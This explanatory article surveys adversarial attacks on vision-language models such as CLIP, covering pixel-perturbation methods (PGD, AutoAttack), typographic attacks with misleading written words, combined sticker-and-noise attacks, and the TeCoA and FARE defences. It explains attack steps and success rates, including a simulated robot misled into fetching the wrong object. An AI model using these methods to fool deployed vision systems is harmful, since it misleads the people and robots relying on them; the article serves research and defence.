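# Pixel robustness and typographic robustness in vision-language models, and whether one training objective can give both

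## The two attacks and how resistance to each is measured

Vision-language models process images and text together. They label photographs, search image collections and process images for chatbots and some robots. Two kinds of attack cause them to make mistakes. In a pixel perturbation, an attacker changes pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing the changes to mislead the model. In a typographic attack, the attacker writes a misleading word on the object or pastes it into the picture, in plain view. For example, a model may label an apple as an iPod if it has a note reading "iPod" stuck to it.

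Researchers have mostly worked on the two problems separately. Some defences train the model on pixel perturbations, others train it to ignore written words, and most papers report results only for the attack they target. Whether one training objective could protect usefully against both depends partly on what each attacker may do to the image and how researchers count failures.

### How CLIP classifies an image

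Most of this research concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI announced in January 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors of the same length. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. Training uses no fixed list of categories. Instead, each step takes a batch of image-caption pairs, raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between the image and every other caption in the batch.

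This makes zero-shot classification possible, meaning classification with no training on the classes in question. The user writes down the candidate classes and puts each into a template such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns the sentences into vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and the image encoder turns the picture into a vector $v$. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, give the resulting probability of class $i$ as

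$$p(y=i)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,v)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\cos(w_j,v)/\tau)}, \qquad \cos(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The predicted class is always the one whose vector is closest in angle to the image's vector. The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP learns in training, only changes how evenly the probability is spread across the classes.

This objective does not separate a picture of a dog from a picture of the word "dog". Web images are full of signs, packaging and slogans, and captions often repeat them, so an encoder that picks up printed words will match more captions. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) traces the typographic weakness to the use of one objective to train the encoder both to recognize objects and to read, which entangles the two abilities.

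Many later encoders follow the same design, including SigLIP, which uses a slightly different loss. For the image encoder, most use a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the picture into square patches. ViT-B/16 is a base-sized ViT with patches 16 pixels wide. Multimodal language models such as LLaVA feed the output of an encoder like this into a language model, which answers in text.

### Two sets of attacked images

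Let $x$ be an image with $d$ pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for CLIP, has $d = 150{,}528$ values. The pixel attacker may choose any image in the set

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{\,x+\delta \;:\; |\delta_k|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } k,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^d\,\}.$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ is small. A budget of 4/255 lets each value move by up to four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

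For text, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, define a function $\mathcal{T}(x, t)$ that superimposes a misleading word $t$ on the image. The look of the word matters too, so it helps to add a second argument $s$ for its font, size, colour and position. If $y$ is the correct label and $W$ the list of possible words, the attacker may choose from

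$$T(x)=\{\,\mathcal{T}(x,t,s)\;:\; t\in W,\; t\neq y,\; s\in S\,\}.$$

Azuma and Matsui built one concrete version of $S$ for their synthetic test images. Their program samples one of three fonts, a size between 20 and 40 points and one of eight colours. It adds a thin outline in a contrasting colour and places the text at a random position where whole words stay visible.

Neither set contains the other. Black ink on a mid-grey surface shifts the pixel values beneath it by about 0.5, which is about 32 times the pixel budget of 4/255. A noise-like perturbation that shifts all 150,528 values by 4/255 stays within the budget but does not form a word in any font. The sets also differ when the change is measured by its total (Euclidean) length. The largest perturbation within 4/255 has a length of about 6, while a word that covers 7% of the pixels and shifts each value there by 0.5 has a length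 of about 51.

Raising $\varepsilon$ until the pixel set includes the images with added text does not solve the problem. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, because every value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. No classifier could reliably identify an object that is no longer in the picture. A model can therefore be correct on every image in $B_\varepsilon(x)$ for any sensible $\varepsilon$ and still fail on $T(x)$, and the reverse is also possible. Only experiments can show whether training on one set helps with the other.

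### Searching for the worst pixels

The pixel set is far too large to try out image by image, so attackers follow the gradient. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change most increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, trims the result back into the budget, and repeats:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,\,y))\big),$$

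where $L$ is the classification loss. PGD depends on a well-chosen $\alpha$, and a badly tuned attack makes a weak model look strong. Auto-PGD (APGD) removes the choice: it starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack, a standard test suite, runs versions of APGD together with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients at all. It counts an image as robust only if every attack fails.

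CLIP has no natural resistance to gradient attacks on pixels. *Pixels still beat text*, an early test of these attacks on CLIP, reports that changing the model's prediction from one class to another was generally very easy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

Pixel robustness is accuracy under the strongest perturbations that a search finds within a stated budget $\varepsilon$. This measured accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, since a better search might find errors that the first one missed. It also means little unless $\varepsilon$ is reported, because any model's accuracy falls as $\varepsilon$ grows.

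### A handwritten label overrides the object

The typographic attack needs no search. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues labelled several common items wrongly by hand and gave photographs of them to CLIP (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). The labels often changed CLIP's classification.

Making attacks by hand with duct tape and markers does not scale, so the team also automated the attack. A program pasted the same text eight times, at fixed coordinates, onto 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard photograph benchmark. A linear classifier on top of CLIP's features then named the object. The attack counted as a success if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class. The word "trash" changed the answer to waste container in 95.4% of images. "Shark" changed it to great white shark in 62.2%, "meow" to Siamese cat in 46.5%, and three dollar signs to piggy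 bank in 36.4%. In each case the text covered between 7% and 8.5% of the pixels. The team had searched for words that worked, so these rates overstate the effect of an arbitrary word.

Their explanation is based on what they call multimodal neurons, units near the end of CLIP's image encoder that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. The researchers used text to activate this neuron and make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

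Two observations support this explanation. First, the team used it to find some of its attacks, including the piggy bank and the waste container, by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text and then trying that text. Second, a few neurons carry much of the evidence for a class. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a sparse classifier using an average of three neurons per class still had the right answer among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. A written word that activates one of those neurons therefore tends to make the model predict that class. Other successful words, such as "pizza" and "rifle", came from a brute-force search through class names, so they test the explanation less well.

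Typographic attacks also require much less of the attacker than pixel attacks. Gradient methods require the model's weights, or at least a similar model to practise on, and a way to alter the digital image, whereas a misleading label can be written with a pen. Iranmanesh and Liu tested typographic attacks on a robot in a simulated home by putting stickers with the name of the target object on nearby surfaces. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in some of them the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it. This result is better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it would. The researchers kept only 59 of 1,199 episodes, because the robot rarely completed its task even without stickers, and they had modified its software so that CLIP could overrule an object detector that printed words do not affect.

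### RTA-100 and SCAM

Defences against typographic attacks are usually tested on two collections of photographs that resemble real attacks. One is RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories. Each object has a tag naming a different object in the collection, such as a frisbee tagged "pen". Azuma and Matsui, who made the collection, varied the tag colour, ink colour and lettering, and took the photographs from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 named the object correctly in 47.2% of the photographs.

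*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) is more varied, with 1,162 photographs covering 660 object labels and 206 attack words. Nine people took the photographs with their own phones, indoors and outdoors, each time placing a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word beside an object. Every photograph exists in three versions. The SCAM version has the handwritten word. In NoSCAM, the researchers painted over the word in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In SynthSCAM, they put the same word back in a computer font. Comparing versions isolates the effect of the word, because the scene is otherwise identical.

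The test is a choice between two answers, the object and the attack word. For a CLIP-style encoder, the closer of the two text vectors wins. A multimodal language model gets a multiple-choice question with both options in random order. The researchers ran 99 encoders and 12 multimodal language models, the newest of them from 2025. This selection shows the range, in per cent of images answered correctly:

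| Model | No word | Handwritten | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI data) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 (LAION-2B data) | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 (WebLI data) | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
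| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Across the 99 encoders, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and the synthetic word by 36. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic text is a reliable substitute for handwriting. Among encoders with over 90% accuracy on the clean images, the two kinds of text did have the same outcome on about 85% of the images. But an average of 154 images fooled the encoder only in the synthetic version, compared with 18 only in the handwritten one, so synthetic text is the harsher test for encoders. Multimodal language models showed no such skew.

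Training data makes a large difference. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 39.7% on the handwritten images, while ten versions of the same network from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models on other datasets, scored from 68.4% to 91.8%. Part of that spread probably reflects the amount of training. The model names indicate that the best scorers among the ten had seen about one billion image-text samples and the worst 13 billion or more, and a model with less training may have learned less about reading text. It is fairer to compare models trained at the same scale. In one such comparison, a model trained on an unfiltered web collection called CommonPool scored 88.7%, but one trained on the same collection scored only 71.2% after its makers had used OpenAI's CLIP to select images that match their captions. The researchers suggest that this filter passes CLIP's weakness on to models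 trained on the selected data. This is plausible because CLIP would give a high score to an image whose printed text repeats the caption.

Encoder size had no noticeable relation to robustness. Models with smaller patches were generally somewhat more susceptible, and larger sticky notes did more damage to nearly every model.

All the LLaVA models in the table use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336. The encoder alone scores 33.9%, but accuracy reaches 84.9% when it is paired with a 34-billion-parameter language model. The encoder's output must therefore still contain a good deal of information about the object that the cosine comparison with two short captions does not bring out. Accuracy does not rise steadily with the size of the language model. LLaVA does no better at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and Gemma 3 gets worse between 4 and 12 billion. The models also differ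 in more than size. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made hardly any difference.

A more robust encoder does not automatically make the system built on it more robust. Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the encoder in a small LLaVA with one that scores 74.8% on SCAM by itself. Accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.5% on the attacked images and from 97.2% to 89.7% on the clean ones. They tested only one pair of encoders with one 7-billion-parameter language model and did no tuning, so a more careful integration might do better.

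### Accuracy and text confusion

A wrong answer on an attacked image can have two causes. The model may have followed the written word, or it may have failed to recognise the object and would have failed without the word too. Liu and colleagues therefore report two figures. With $x'_i$ for the attacked image, $y_i$ for the true object, $t_i$ for the misleading word and $F$ for the model's answer, they are

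$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[F(x'_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{text confusion rate}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[F(x'_i)=t_i].$$

On RTA-100, a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B names the object in 56.3% of images, the written word in 30.8% (its text confusion rate), and neither in 12.9%. The larger ViT-H/14 has a similar accuracy of 53.4% but a text confusion rate of 42.0%, so the written word accounts for nearly all its errors. A defence that suppresses reading could therefore raise accuracy much more on ViT-H/14 than on ViT-B/16.

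A test with two options can't make this distinction, because every wrong answer is the attack word. In SCAM's full results, two ViT-B/32 encoders score 74.7% and 74.3% on the handwritten images, so they look equally robust if judged by accuracy under attack. The first, trained on LAION-2B, scores 98.5% when the word is removed, so the word lowers its accuracy by 24 points. The second, trained on a very small dataset, scores 74.7% when the word is removed. It apparently cannot read, and it misses a quarter of the objects with or without the word.

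The same problem affects any defence that damages ordinary recognition, as adversarial training on pixels often does. The text confusion rate may drop because the model reads less, while accuracy on attacked images stays flat or falls because the model also recognises fewer objects. Random guessing can also produce a low text confusion rate, since a model that guesses among 100 classes would name the written word about 1% of the time. Evaluations therefore need to report clean accuracy alongside both figures and include enough possible answers that a random guess will usually miss the attack word.

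The two tests also differ in how hard the attacker tries. A pixel test searches for the worst perturbation against the particular model. RTA-100 and SCAM fix one word and one placement per photograph in advance, so every model is tested on the same pictures. A typographic score of 80% is therefore an average over these fixed attempts, and an attacker who could try several words or use a bigger note would lower it.

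## Stickers and pixel noise on the same image: a 2021 experiment on CLIP

In March 2021, two days after OpenAI published its photographs of mislabelled objects, the machine learning researcher Stanislav Fort combined both kinds of attack on the same image. A sticker reading "bird" could make CLIP label a dog as a bird. Fort found that pixel changes that were very hard to see could then change the label again, to a class that neither the picture nor the sticker showed. His blog post, *Pixels still beat text*, is informal, and most of its evidence is single images, but it raises a problem for any defence tested against the two attacks only separately.

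### The stickers and the pixel attack

Fort used CIFAR-10, whose 10,000 test images fall into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CLIP classified each image zero-shot by choosing among the ten names. Fort handwrote the class names on paper, saved each word as an image file and digitally pasted these "stickers" onto the photographs.

The pixel attack was the one that Fort, in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, had described in January 2021. The attacker picks a target class $t$ and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that makes CLIP more confident of that class:

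$$x \leftarrow x-\eta\,\nabla_x\big[-\log p(y=t\mid x)\big].$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, this typically gave the target class a probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps. Unlike PGD, the procedure as Fort describes it does not trim the perturbation back to a fixed size limit after each step. Fort judged by eye that the changes were small, and neither post gives a value for $\varepsilon$, so the results can't be compared with accuracy figures at a fixed $\varepsilon$ such as 4/255.

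The January post also gives evidence about how the perturbations work. When Fort altered an image of an airplane until CLIP labelled it "frog", CLIP also matched it to "toad" in a list of alternative names. Another airplane image, altered towards "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Fort concluded that CLIP associates the perturbed image with the broad concept, and that the perturbation doesn't just exploit a quirk of one label. If so, stickers and perturbations both work by moving the image's vector towards that of a different class.

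### Correct stickers raise accuracy but don't stop the pixel attack

CLIP classified 87.37% of the 10,000 test images correctly without stickers, making 1,263 errors. Fort then pasted the correct class name onto every image, and CLIP classified all of them correctly.

This result mainly measures reading, because a model that ignored the photograph and matched the sticker to the list of classes would also score 100%. CLIP can behave much like that even when the word has no meaning. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which CLIP had to name the ink colour of the made-up word "zarp" and chose "zarp" as the colour in every trial.

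The correct stickers did not protect the images from pixel perturbations. In one example, CLIP mistook a frog for a bird, and a "frog" sticker corrected the error. A small perturbation then made CLIP confident that the image showed an automobile. Fort found this counterintuitive because the stickers had made the task much easier.

A rough calculation explains how both can be true. Let $m(x)$ be the gap between CLIP's score for the correct class and its score for the attacker's target. For a small budget $\varepsilon$, the most that a perturbation can reduce this gap is approximately

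$$\varepsilon\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_k}\right|.$$

At CLIP's usual input size, the sum has 150,528 terms, so it can be large even if each pixel value has very little influence. The attack succeeds when the reduction exceeds $m(x)$. A correct sticker increases $m(x)$, but it may not shrink the sum, and may even increase it. Accuracy shows only that $m(x)$ is positive for every wrong class.

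### Wrong stickers and a third class

In the main test, Fort pasted a wrong class name onto an image that CLIP had classified correctly, then perturbed the pixels to push CLIP towards a third class. Producing a third class required more than cancelling the sticker's effect, whereas a perturbation could have restored the original class just by making the word harder to read. Fort shows three images on which the perturbation produced the third class.

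The post gives no success rate for either step. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) measured one for words alone in *Language-biased image classification*. They put each of 150 words on each of 274 images and recorded how often the word changed CLIP ViT-B/32's label. With 12 broad category words, and the same 12 words as the possible answers, the label changed in 92.77% of cases. With 138 more specific words, it changed in 73.97%. A wrong word therefore usually changes the label, but it fails often enough that a few chosen examples could mislead.

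Fort doubted that a sticker should count as an adversarial attack in the traditional sense. This doubt is partly justified, because a photograph of a dog with a "bird" sticker contains the word "bird", and a list of ten class names does not specify whether CLIP should label the animal or the writing. But a person asked to name the object would still answer "dog", which is the answer a robot or an image search usually needs.

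### Perturbing only the sticker or only the background

Ten days later, after discussions with two other researchers, Fort added tests of where the perturbation has to be. In the main example, a "deer" sticker had made CLIP label a bird as a deer, and the attack's target label was "automobile". CLIP gave "automobile" a probability of 98% when Fort allowed changes to every pixel, and 96% when only the pixels outside the sticker could change. The word was untouched in the second case, so the attack did not depend on damaging it.

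Changing only the pixels inside the sticker had less effect with the same perturbation budget. CLIP still gave "deer" some probability in this example, and on many other images the attack failed to change the answer. In a case that Fort calls quite typical, the attack raised the probability of both the target class "ship" and "bird", the animal in the photograph, but neither came first. Fort suggests that the perturbation partly damaged CLIP's reading of the sticker, which gave the rest of the picture more influence.

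Fort concluded that CLIP's reading of the sticker was less fragile than its response to the rest of the image, but added that the sticker's small area might be the reason. The calculation above supports this caution, because the sum has only a tenth as many terms if the attacker may change only a tenth of the pixels. A fair test would also perturb a patch of background the same size as the sticker, but Fort reports no such comparison.

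Text reading is not immune to pixel attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) cites work from 2018 that attacked text-recognition systems by perturbing images of printed text. If a defence finds and erases words before the image reaches the encoder, an attacker could aim the perturbation at the word finder.

Fort also put the "deer" sticker, already perturbed towards "automobile", on new, otherwise unaltered photographs. The probabilities of "deer" and "automobile" both rose slightly, but CLIP still chose the object in the photograph. Fort's two examples suggest that the perturbation worked only with the image for which Fort had computed it, and that an attacker therefore could not print one such sticker and reuse it.

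Fort also took the result to mean that the perturbation had disrupted the word. This is less certain, because the post does not show what the unperturbed "deer" sticker would have done on the same two photographs, and in the test by Lemesle and colleagues about a quarter of the specific words left the label unchanged even without any perturbation.

### Alternating the two attacks

In the last experiment, Fort alternated the two attacks. A "truck" sticker on a picture of a cat moved CLIP's answer partly to "truck". Perturbing the pixels then made CLIP confidently answer "dog". Fort kept adding "truck" stickers and perturbing the image towards "dog" after each one. CLIP's answer tended to follow the most recent change, however many stickers were already on the image.

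This weakens the claim in the post's title. In the main test, Fort always applied the perturbation last and computed it against the image with the sticker already in place. The sticker was a fixed word, not adjusted to the image or the model, so the test compared an optimized attack with an unoptimized one. A new sticker added last covered some of the perturbed pixels and changed the image for which Fort had computed the rest.

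Order also matters for other combinations of attacks. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, applied pixel noise, rotation and changes of colour, brightness and contrast to the same image one after another. Searching for the most damaging order, rather than using a random one, raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet. When the word is written on the object itself, the noise can only be added after the camera has captured the word.

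### A third set of attacked images

Only the two accuracy figures, 87.37% and 100%, come from the whole test set. Everything else in Fort's post is a hand-picked example, including the 98% and 96%, which are CLIP's probabilities for a single image. The examples show that images with both attacks can fool CLIP, but not how often. Fort also tested only an undefended model, which either attack alone can fool, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that resists each attack separately would also resist both together.

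A model that withstands each attack alone might still fail when both are applied. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points, and a misleading word and a pixel perturbation each cut that lead by 2. Either attack alone leaves the correct class ahead by 1, but if their effects add up, both together put it behind by 1.

In the notation of the previous section, a model that faces either attack has to be correct on $B_\varepsilon(x)$, the images with small pixel changes, and on $T(x)$, the images with a misleading word. A model that faces both in one image also has to be correct on

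$$C_\varepsilon(x)=\bigcup_{x'\in T(x)}B_\varepsilon(x').$$

This set contains every image that differs from some image with a misleading word by no more than the pixel budget. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien et al., 2022) defines a combined set in the same way for pixel noise and small rotations or shifts. Later work, such as *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), also combines text images with small pixel perturbations.

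Experiments on ordinary image classifiers show how much lower accuracy can be when a model faces both attacks at once than when it faces either alone. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, made the attacker split one budget between rotation and noise, so using 60% of the allowed rotation left 40% of the allowed noise. Rowe and colleagues let the attacker use both in full. All the models in the table were trained against both attacks, but never against both in the same image. Figures are percentages of images classified correctly, and MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

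| Test | Dataset | Either attack | Both in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and rotation, shared budget (Tramèr and Boneh) | MNIST | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| Noise and rotation, shared budget (Tramèr and Boneh) | CIFAR-10 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| Two kinds of noise, shared budget (Tramèr and Boneh) | CIFAR-10 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| Noise and rotation, full budgets (Rowe and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 49.9 | 14.3 |

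Mixing two kinds of noise under a shared budget adds little. In the example with the 3-point lead, half of each attack cuts the lead by 1 + 1 = 2, no more than one full attack does. Adding rotation to noise does more damage even under a shared budget, and far more when the attacker can use both in full. The full-budget test is closer to the sticker case, because an attacker who writes a word on an object can still use the full amount of pixel noise.

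The size of the drop may be quite different for words, because rotation moves the whole picture, while a word leaves most of it unchanged and adds evidence for a particular class. But given the last row, we can't treat good results on the two separate tests as evidence about the combination. When Rowe and colleagues also trained on combined images, accuracy on those images rose from 14.3% to 35.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one point.

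The combined set also needs its own search. Rowe and colleagues first looked for the most damaging rotation and then added noise to the rotated image. The equivalent for text would be to find the most misleading word and placement and then perturb the pixels of the resulting image. This can miss the worst case, because a word that does less damage alone may leave the image easier to perturb. Running the pixel search on several words per image would give a more reliable figure but would take proportionally more computation.

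*CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark for combined attacks, is a precedent for reporting the results side by side. It lists accuracy on clean images, under pixel noise, under changes such as hue shifts and rotation, and under all of them together. A CIFAR-10 model that Hsiung and colleagues trained on combined attacks scores 85.4%, 41.9%, 70.3% and 21.7%, respectively.

Adding pixel noise to images with stickers could lower the text confusion rate without making the model any better at ignoring text. Pixel noise led CLIP to label Fort's bird with the "deer" sticker an "automobile", which was wrong but did not match the sticker. On a test made up of such images, the text confusion rate and the accuracy would both be zero.

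## TeCoA and FARE: fine-tuning CLIP against pixel perturbations

Fort tested a CLIP model that had no defence against either attack. The standard defence against pixel perturbations is adversarial training, which repeatedly generates attack images against the current model and trains the model on them. Training CLIP this way from scratch takes a lot of compute, so TeCoA (2023) and FARE (2024) only fine-tune the image encoder of an already trained CLIP model. Both make the encoder far more accurate under pixel attacks but less accurate on many kinds of ordinary photographs. Neither was designed to defend against written words, but their loss functions have different consequences for a model that relies too heavily on text in images.

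### The min-max problem and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest total loss on the training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Adversarial training replaces each image with the worst one that the attacker could make from it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} L(\theta;\,z,\,y_i).$$

As before, $B_\varepsilon(x_i)$ contains every image that differs from $x_i$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel value. The attacker searches this set for the image with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and training minimizes that loss (the outer minimum).

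Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced FARE in *Robust CLIP* (2024) and trained both it and TeCoA with the same procedure. In each training step, the program takes 128 photographs from ImageNet and perturbs them with ten steps of PGD, using a step size of 1/255 and holding the encoder's weights fixed. Then it holds the perturbations fixed, computes the loss on the perturbed images and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Because the weights have changed, the program computes new perturbations for the next batch.

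Each step therefore needs about eleven passes through the encoder, ten for the attack and one to update the weights, where ordinary training needs one. This would have added a lot of compute to CLIP's original training, which went through 400 million images 32 times, but fine-tuning goes through ImageNet's about 1.2 million images only twice. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that, even with the extra passes, fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute used in the original training.

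To test the finished classifiers, Schlarmann and colleagues used stronger attacks than in training: two from AutoAttack, each running for 100 steps.

### TeCoA: matching attacked images to class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2023). According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), they observed that standard adversarial training breaks the match between image and text vectors that zero-shot classification depends on. TeCoA uses the text vectors in its loss to protect that match.

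Let $f_\theta(z)$ be the encoder's vector for an image $z$, and let $w_1,\dots,w_K$ be the text vectors for ImageNet's $K=1{,}000$ class names, each in the usual template. The text encoder stays frozen, so the $w_k$ never change. Leaving out the temperature, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\theta;\,z,\,y)=-\log\frac{\exp(s_y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(s_k)},\qquad s_k=\cos(w_k,f_\theta(z)).$$

This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, with CLIP's similarity scores as the class scores. Minimising it moves the vector of an attacked dog photograph towards the text vector for its breed and away from the text vectors for the other 999 classes.

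The first version of TeCoA used a weak attack in training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that this version used two PGD steps at $\varepsilon=1/255$ and ten epochs, and that the later recipe of ten PGD steps and two epochs works better. The TeCoA results at 4/255 below come from models trained with the later recipe.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this loss. It involves only ImageNet's class names, so training can distort the encoder's response to any other text without raising the loss. It also depends only on the direction of the image vector, because cosine similarity ignores length. A multimodal language model such as LLaVA does not normalize the encoder's output, so an arbitrary change in length can degrade the language model's answers.

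### FARE: staying close to the original encoder

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses neither labels nor text. Its target for each image is the vector that the original encoder $f_0$ gives the unperturbed version:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\theta;\,x)=\max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\big\|f_\theta(z)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Because $B_\varepsilon(x)$ includes the unperturbed image, a low loss means that small perturbations hardly change the new encoder's vector and that the new encoder nearly matches the old one on the clean image. This match is meant to let users put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else.

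Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that staying close to the old vector preserves zero-shot classification. For any text vector $w$,

$$\big|\cos(w,f_\theta(x))-\cos(w,f_0(x))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|_2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}.$$

If the new vector differs from the old one by 1% of the old one's length, its similarity score with any possible caption can change by at most 0.02. TeCoA's loss constrains the scores only for the 1,000 captions used in its training.

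The loss covers only the encoder's summary output for the whole image, but LLaVA uses the outputs for individual patches from the second-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues found in early experiments that training on the summary alone was good enough for LLaVA, but the theorem doesn't cover the patch outputs.

### What the two losses imply for misleading text

The following argument is derived from the formulas, not from experiments. Let $x'$ be an image of an apple with a note reading "iPod" on it, which the original encoder labels as an iPod. FARE's loss treats $x'$ like any other clean image. If the loss on $x'$ is zero, then $f_\theta(z)=f_0(x')$ for every $z$ in $B_\varepsilon(x')$, including $x'$ itself. The new encoder then also labels the apple as an iPod, and no pixel perturbation within the budget can change that label. An encoder with zero FARE loss on images containing misleading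 words would be exactly as accurate on them with such perturbations as the original encoder is without them.

A real encoder never reaches zero loss, but the theorem shows how small an error is enough to guarantee that the typographic weakness remains. Suppose the original encoder prefers the written word to the true object by a margin $g$ in cosine similarity, and the new vector for $x'$ differs from the old one by a fraction $r$ of the old one's length. Each of the two scores can change by at most $2r$, so the new encoder still prefers the written word whenever $g>4r$. The more closely FARE reproduces the original vectors for such images, the more of the original typographic weakness it preserves. How closely it reproduces them is uncertain, since ImageNet contains few photographs with misleading notes, if any.

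A similar loss with a different target could work against misleading text. In the notation of the first section, the term would be $\|f_\theta(\mathcal{T}(x,t,s))-f_0(x)\|_2^2$, which compares the fine-tuned encoder's vector for the image with the word to the original encoder's vector for the photograph without it. FARE does not train on pairs of images with and without added text.

TeCoA has a label for each image, so it can penalise the model for following text. The derivative of its loss with respect to a class score is

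$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{TeCoA}}}{\partial s_k}=p_k-\mathbf 1[k=y],$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$. If a training photograph labelled "Granny Smith" had a note reading "iPod" on it, the model would give "iPod" a high probability, and the training step would push that score down. But if the photograph showed an iPod with its name printed on the case, reading the name would raise the correct score and lower the loss. A word that names none of the 1,000 classes, such as "sale", has no score of its own to push down.

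TeCoA therefore discourages CLIP from reading text only to the extent that text in the training images conflicts with the labels. Such conflicts are probably rare, because text in a photograph of an object tends to describe that object. The pixel attack doesn't create them either, because a perturbation of 4/255 is too small to form a plainly visible word.

### Gains and costs at 4/255

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares TeCoA and FARE on CLIP ViT-L/14. Training and the attacks in the table both use a perturbation budget of 4/255. Figures are percentages, and the last three rows are results from LLaVA with each model as its vision encoder.

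| Test | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 75.5 | 74.9 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet, attacked | 0 | 42.5 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-A, clean | 70.8 | 19.8 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet-A, attacked | 0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| VQAv2, clean | 71.5 | 61.8 | 66.4 |
| TextVQA, clean | 37.0 | 19.5 | 26.2 |
| TextVQA, attacked | 0.0 | 10.5 | 10.2 |

In the two attacked ImageNet rows, the original model is a version of CLIP that takes slightly larger images. Schlarmann and colleagues also measured 0.0% on ImageNet for the standard version.

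On ImageNet, TeCoA reaches over 40% accuracy under attack and loses less than a point of clean accuracy. The loss is small partly because TeCoA trained on ImageNet's labels, which raises its clean accuracy there and offsets some of the damage. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, TeCoA loses 51 points and FARE loses 47. Some of this drop occurs because the starting model, OpenAI's CLIP, does unusually well on ImageNet-A. A model of the same size trained on the public LAION-400M collection scores 46.5%, but both fine-tuned models score only about half that or less.

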